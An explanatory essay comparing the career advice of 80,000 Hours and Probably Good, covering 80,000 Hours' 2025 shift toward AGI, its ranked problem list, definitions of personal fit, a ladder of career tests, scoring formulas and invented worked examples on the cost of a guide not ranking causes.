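80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the top problem since 2016, but for years it also kept researching many other causes. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as humans can. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the organisation made this change mainly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to help people influence it before laws and norms were in place.

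After the decision, 80,000 Hours would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep old articles online and still list other jobs on its job board, but be more selective about them. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that its decision would make other causes more neglected. It said it was glad that organisations such as Probably Good existed. One critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

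In June 2025 the organisation revised its list of problems. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes two changes that matter here. AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize control, went in near the top. The separate categories also became a more unified ranking. By April 2026 80,000 Hours listed its core problems in this order:

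1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration
3. engineered pandemics
4. great power conflict
5. factory farming
6. global health
7. climate change

The same seven were there in June 2026. A further group of "emerging priorities" includes the moral status of digital minds. That topic and the concern about concentrated power both overlap with Probably Good's May article. The two organisations therefore describe many of the same AI problems and differ mainly in how strongly they steer readers towards them.

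80,000 Hours published a revised career guide in May 2026, free online and also as a book. The fifth of its 15 parts, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, starts with global poverty, then covers factory farming, future generations, engineered pandemics and finally AI, whose risks it ranks highest. It estimates that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact more than 100 times.

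The order of the list is approximate. In 2016, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It later stopped using numerical scores. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it explained that the calculations hadn't really been the basis for its views and had seemed more precise than they were. On its problem page in early 2026, 80,000 Hours said it was "pretty sure" that the exact order was wrong in at least some ways.

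### Audience and uncertainty

When asked in 2023 how it differed from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good replied that it often focused on other causes, such as global health, and wanted to reach people from a wider range of countries, educational backgrounds and worldviews. It considered its greater uncertainty the most significant difference in how it gave advice. It also said its main motive was to get more of this work done, whether or not the result resembled 80,000 Hours.

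The two guides' audiences have since become more similar in career stage. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, its guide was first written for recent graduates who had the privilege of being able to focus on their impact, and has since been expanded for people changing direction in mid-career. Probably Good's July 2025 guide is for people at every career stage. After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, Jess Binksmith, who works there, said its career guide should still be useful whatever cause a reader prefers.

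The larger difference is in what readers already believe. Probably Good tends to send people who are committed to longtermism to 80,000 Hours, especially if they also accept its priority career paths. Probably Good supports longtermist causes too, but regards 80,000 Hours as the specialist. On its problem page, 80,000 Hours suggests Probably Good to readers who have tried and failed to become motivated by its top problems.

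Both organisations say they are very uncertain, but they respond to uncertainty differently. 80,000 Hours makes a best guess about the most pressing problems and acts on it. It judges by expected value, so it is fairly willing to recommend problems where nobody knows whether the work has much effect. Probably Good gives relatively more weight to moral uncertainty and worldview diversification, so it focuses more on giving readers information and tools for making decisions than on giving them final conclusions. An adviser with thousands of readers can diversify by helping some into AI safety and others into malaria work.

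However, Probably Good's version of worldview diversification is looser than Coefficient Giving's because it leaves the decision to its readers, so the balance between causes depends on who reads the guide. If Probably Good thought that 40% of its readers should work on AI but only 5% were interested, an agnostic guide would do little to close the gap.

### Fit, tests and formulas

The guides also define personal fit differently. Probably Good defines it by how well a person matches a role. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines it as "your chance of succeeding in a job compared to average". It later also defines fit as how well you expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, if you work at it.

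The two 80,000 Hours definitions of fit can give different numbers. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of becoming a successful researcher, compared with an average of 10%, but would probably produce only 1.3 times as much useful research as a typical researcher. Her fit is 2 on the first definition and 1.3 on the second. The second is closer to what someone would need to calculate impact. Probably Good defines fit as a match, which has no numerical value until someone decides how to score it.

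80,000 Hours doubts that anyone can work out their fit by introspection. It cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies on the tests employers use to choose staff. Structured interviews had the highest correlation with later job performance, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples, 0.24 for a match between interests and occupation, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which 80,000 Hours considers closest to trusting one's gut. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in performance unexplained. These figures are about employers judging candidates, so they are only indirect evidence about people judging themselves.

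Its alternative is a "ladder" of tests, in which a reader starts with the cheapest and reconsiders after each one:

1. Read about the career and ask AI chatbots what the jobs are like (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone in the field (2 hours).
3. Ask a friend for an outside view (2 hours).
4. Speak to three more people in the field and read one or two books (20 hours).
5. Do a relevant project, volunteer or apply for jobs (1–4 weeks).
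6. Only then consider an internship, a work placement or graduate study (2–24 months).

The first four steps together take less than 30 hours. A software engineer curious about AI safety research could finish them in a month of evenings before giving up any paid work. 80,000 Hours advises stopping when the best guess no longer changes or when the time set aside for the decision runs out.

The same chapter gives a formula for comparing careers:

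long-term career satisfaction = career capital + immediate impact + supportive conditions + personal fit

Immediate impact covers how pressing the problem is and how much the person contributes to solving it. Supportive conditions include engaging work, helpful colleagues and having basic needs met. 80,000 Hours' formula adds fit to the other terms, but the organization then says that career capital and impact also depend on fit, and treats fit as a multiplier of a job's average impact. EA Forum's *Career framework* describes a version of the model that adds three factors and multiplies the sum by a fourth.

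Whether fit is added or multiplied can decide which job wins, as in this invented example.

| | Job D | Job E |
|---|---|---|
| Career capital | 4 | 3 |
| Immediate impact | 6 | 3 |
| Supportive conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Personal fit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All four added | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| First three added, then multiplied by fit | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Job D scores highest under the printed formula even though the reader would do it badly. That conflicts with the chapter's advice never to take a high-impact job that you'd be bad at, so multiplying is the better reading. Multiplying is also imperfect, because being bad at a job doesn't halve the salary or lengthen the commute.

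SELF estimates only the impact of a role. It has no term for supportive conditions or for career capital, which Probably Good treats separately. If a reader multiplies SELF's four factors, a job that does no immediate good scores zero, however much the person learns there. The 80,000 Hours formula would still count those skills, but because SELF has a narrower scope, the two guides disagree less than the scores suggest. A reader could use SELF's problem significance, method efficacy and role leverage to estimate "immediate impact" in the 80,000 Hours formula.

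Probably Good's guide shares much of its method with 80,000 Hours' guide. Both organisations ask readers to compare problems, build career capital and investigate their main uncertainties before they commit. Probably Good acknowledged drawing on 80,000 Hours' research when it introduced SELF.

### The cost of not ranking causes

If the choice of problem matters more than anything else, and AI is the most pressing problem, a guide that leaves the choice open may waste much of its readers' potential. 80,000 Hours holds both premises, although it doesn't direct the argument at Probably Good. It also argues that people who refuse to compare problems still end up prioritising some of them, only "without thinking much about it". Probably Good does ask its readers to compare problems, so the objection to its guide is that it doesn't tell them which problem is most pressing.

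A guide could do less good by not ranking causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job in AI safety does 100 units of good and a job in any other cause does 1. Out of every 100 readers, 30 go into AI safety after reading a guide that ranks it first, and 10 after reading a guide that doesn't rank causes. The rest work on other causes. Every 100 readers of the first guide then do 3,070 units of good, and every 100 readers of the second do 1,090. The guide without a ranking would need about 2.8 times as many readers to do as much good.

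Probably Good might attract some of those extra readers. When 80,000 Hours defended its new strategy, it conceded that a stronger focus on AI could make it harder to reach its traditional audience, which might even reduce its impact on AI. It thought keeping a broader focus had drawbacks too, including failing to communicate its real views. Probably Good also avoids part of the downside by referring committed longtermists to 80,000 Hours. Readers who are undecided or have never seriously considered AI are the most likely to lose out.

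The result depends heavily on the factor of 100. 80,000 Hours says that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on many familiar causes, but its example of a familiar cause is education in rich countries. It also estimates that the most effective work on global poverty does over 100 times as much good as work on social issues in rich countries. A teacher in London who moves into malaria work after reading Probably Good may therefore already be doing 100 times as much good as before. If AI safety is only three times as valuable as the alternatives Probably Good suggests, the totals in the example fall to 160 and 120, and a third more readers would make up the difference.

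Probably Good replies, as it has since its founding documents, that people reasonably disagree about values. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this. On its problem page, it lists the views that drive its ranking: that AGI will be transformative and may come soon, that existential risks deserve priority because of their scale, that future generations matter, and that very uncertain work can be worthwhile. Without all of these views, 80,000 Hours says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. For someone who also gives no weight to animals, global health might come first.

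But values may matter less here than this suggests. 80,000 Hours adds that if AGI were transformative and arrived as soon as 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first for someone who cared only about people alive today. A reader who rejects longtermism therefore needs another reason to put AI lower, such as thinking that AGI is far off, that the risk is small, or that one more person can do little about it. Probably Good can't easily give the first reason, given its statement of May 2026. The third is more promising, since someone who can't reduce a risk would do better to work on something else, even if the risk is very large.

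Both organisations also consider personal fit. 80,000 Hours says that someone may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better, so a less pressing problem can be the right choice. In a 2026 comment about its job board, Probably Good similarly defended listing jobs beyond those it has most confidence in, citing fit, counterfactual impact and "absorbency", which is how many more people a field can usefully take in. Users can filter the board for the jobs Probably Good rates most highly, so it does grade jobs even though it doesn't rank causes.

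Fit is a good reason for a particular reader to choose another cause, but a weaker reason for a guide not to rank causes. An adviser can say that AI comes first and also tell people who would be bad at the work to do something else. 80,000 Hours does this when it says that not everyone in its audience should work on its top problems.

The field can also hire only a limited number of people. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI, which makes the problem neglected but also means that there aren't many posts to fill. Its career review *AI safety technical research* warns that jobs are difficult to get because the field is short of managers, and that applicants need a strong quantitative background. Its review *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that work on expanding the field has few obvious entry points and provides relatively weak career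 capital outside AI safety.

In the original example, suppose that only 8 AI safety jobs are open to each group of 100 readers, and that anyone who applies without success does no good that year. The guide that ranks AI first now produces 8 × 100 + 70, or 870 units, because 22 of its readers are still looking for work. The other guide produces 8 × 100 + 90, or 890. The first guide regains its lead if choosing from 30 applicants instead of 10 lets employers find people who are more than 2.5% better. 80,000 Hours believes that the best researchers achieve many times as much as typical ones, so it has good reason to want a larger pool, even though this leaves 22 applicants without a job.

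The shortage of jobs also doesn't affect everyone equally. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says the field needs experienced managers who know the subject and have good strategic judgement, and that the best candidates are often later in their careers. More managers could make room for more researchers. A veteran charity director who finds Probably Good through an interest in global health may be one of the people AI safety organisations most need, and a guide without a ranking gives that director less reason to find out.
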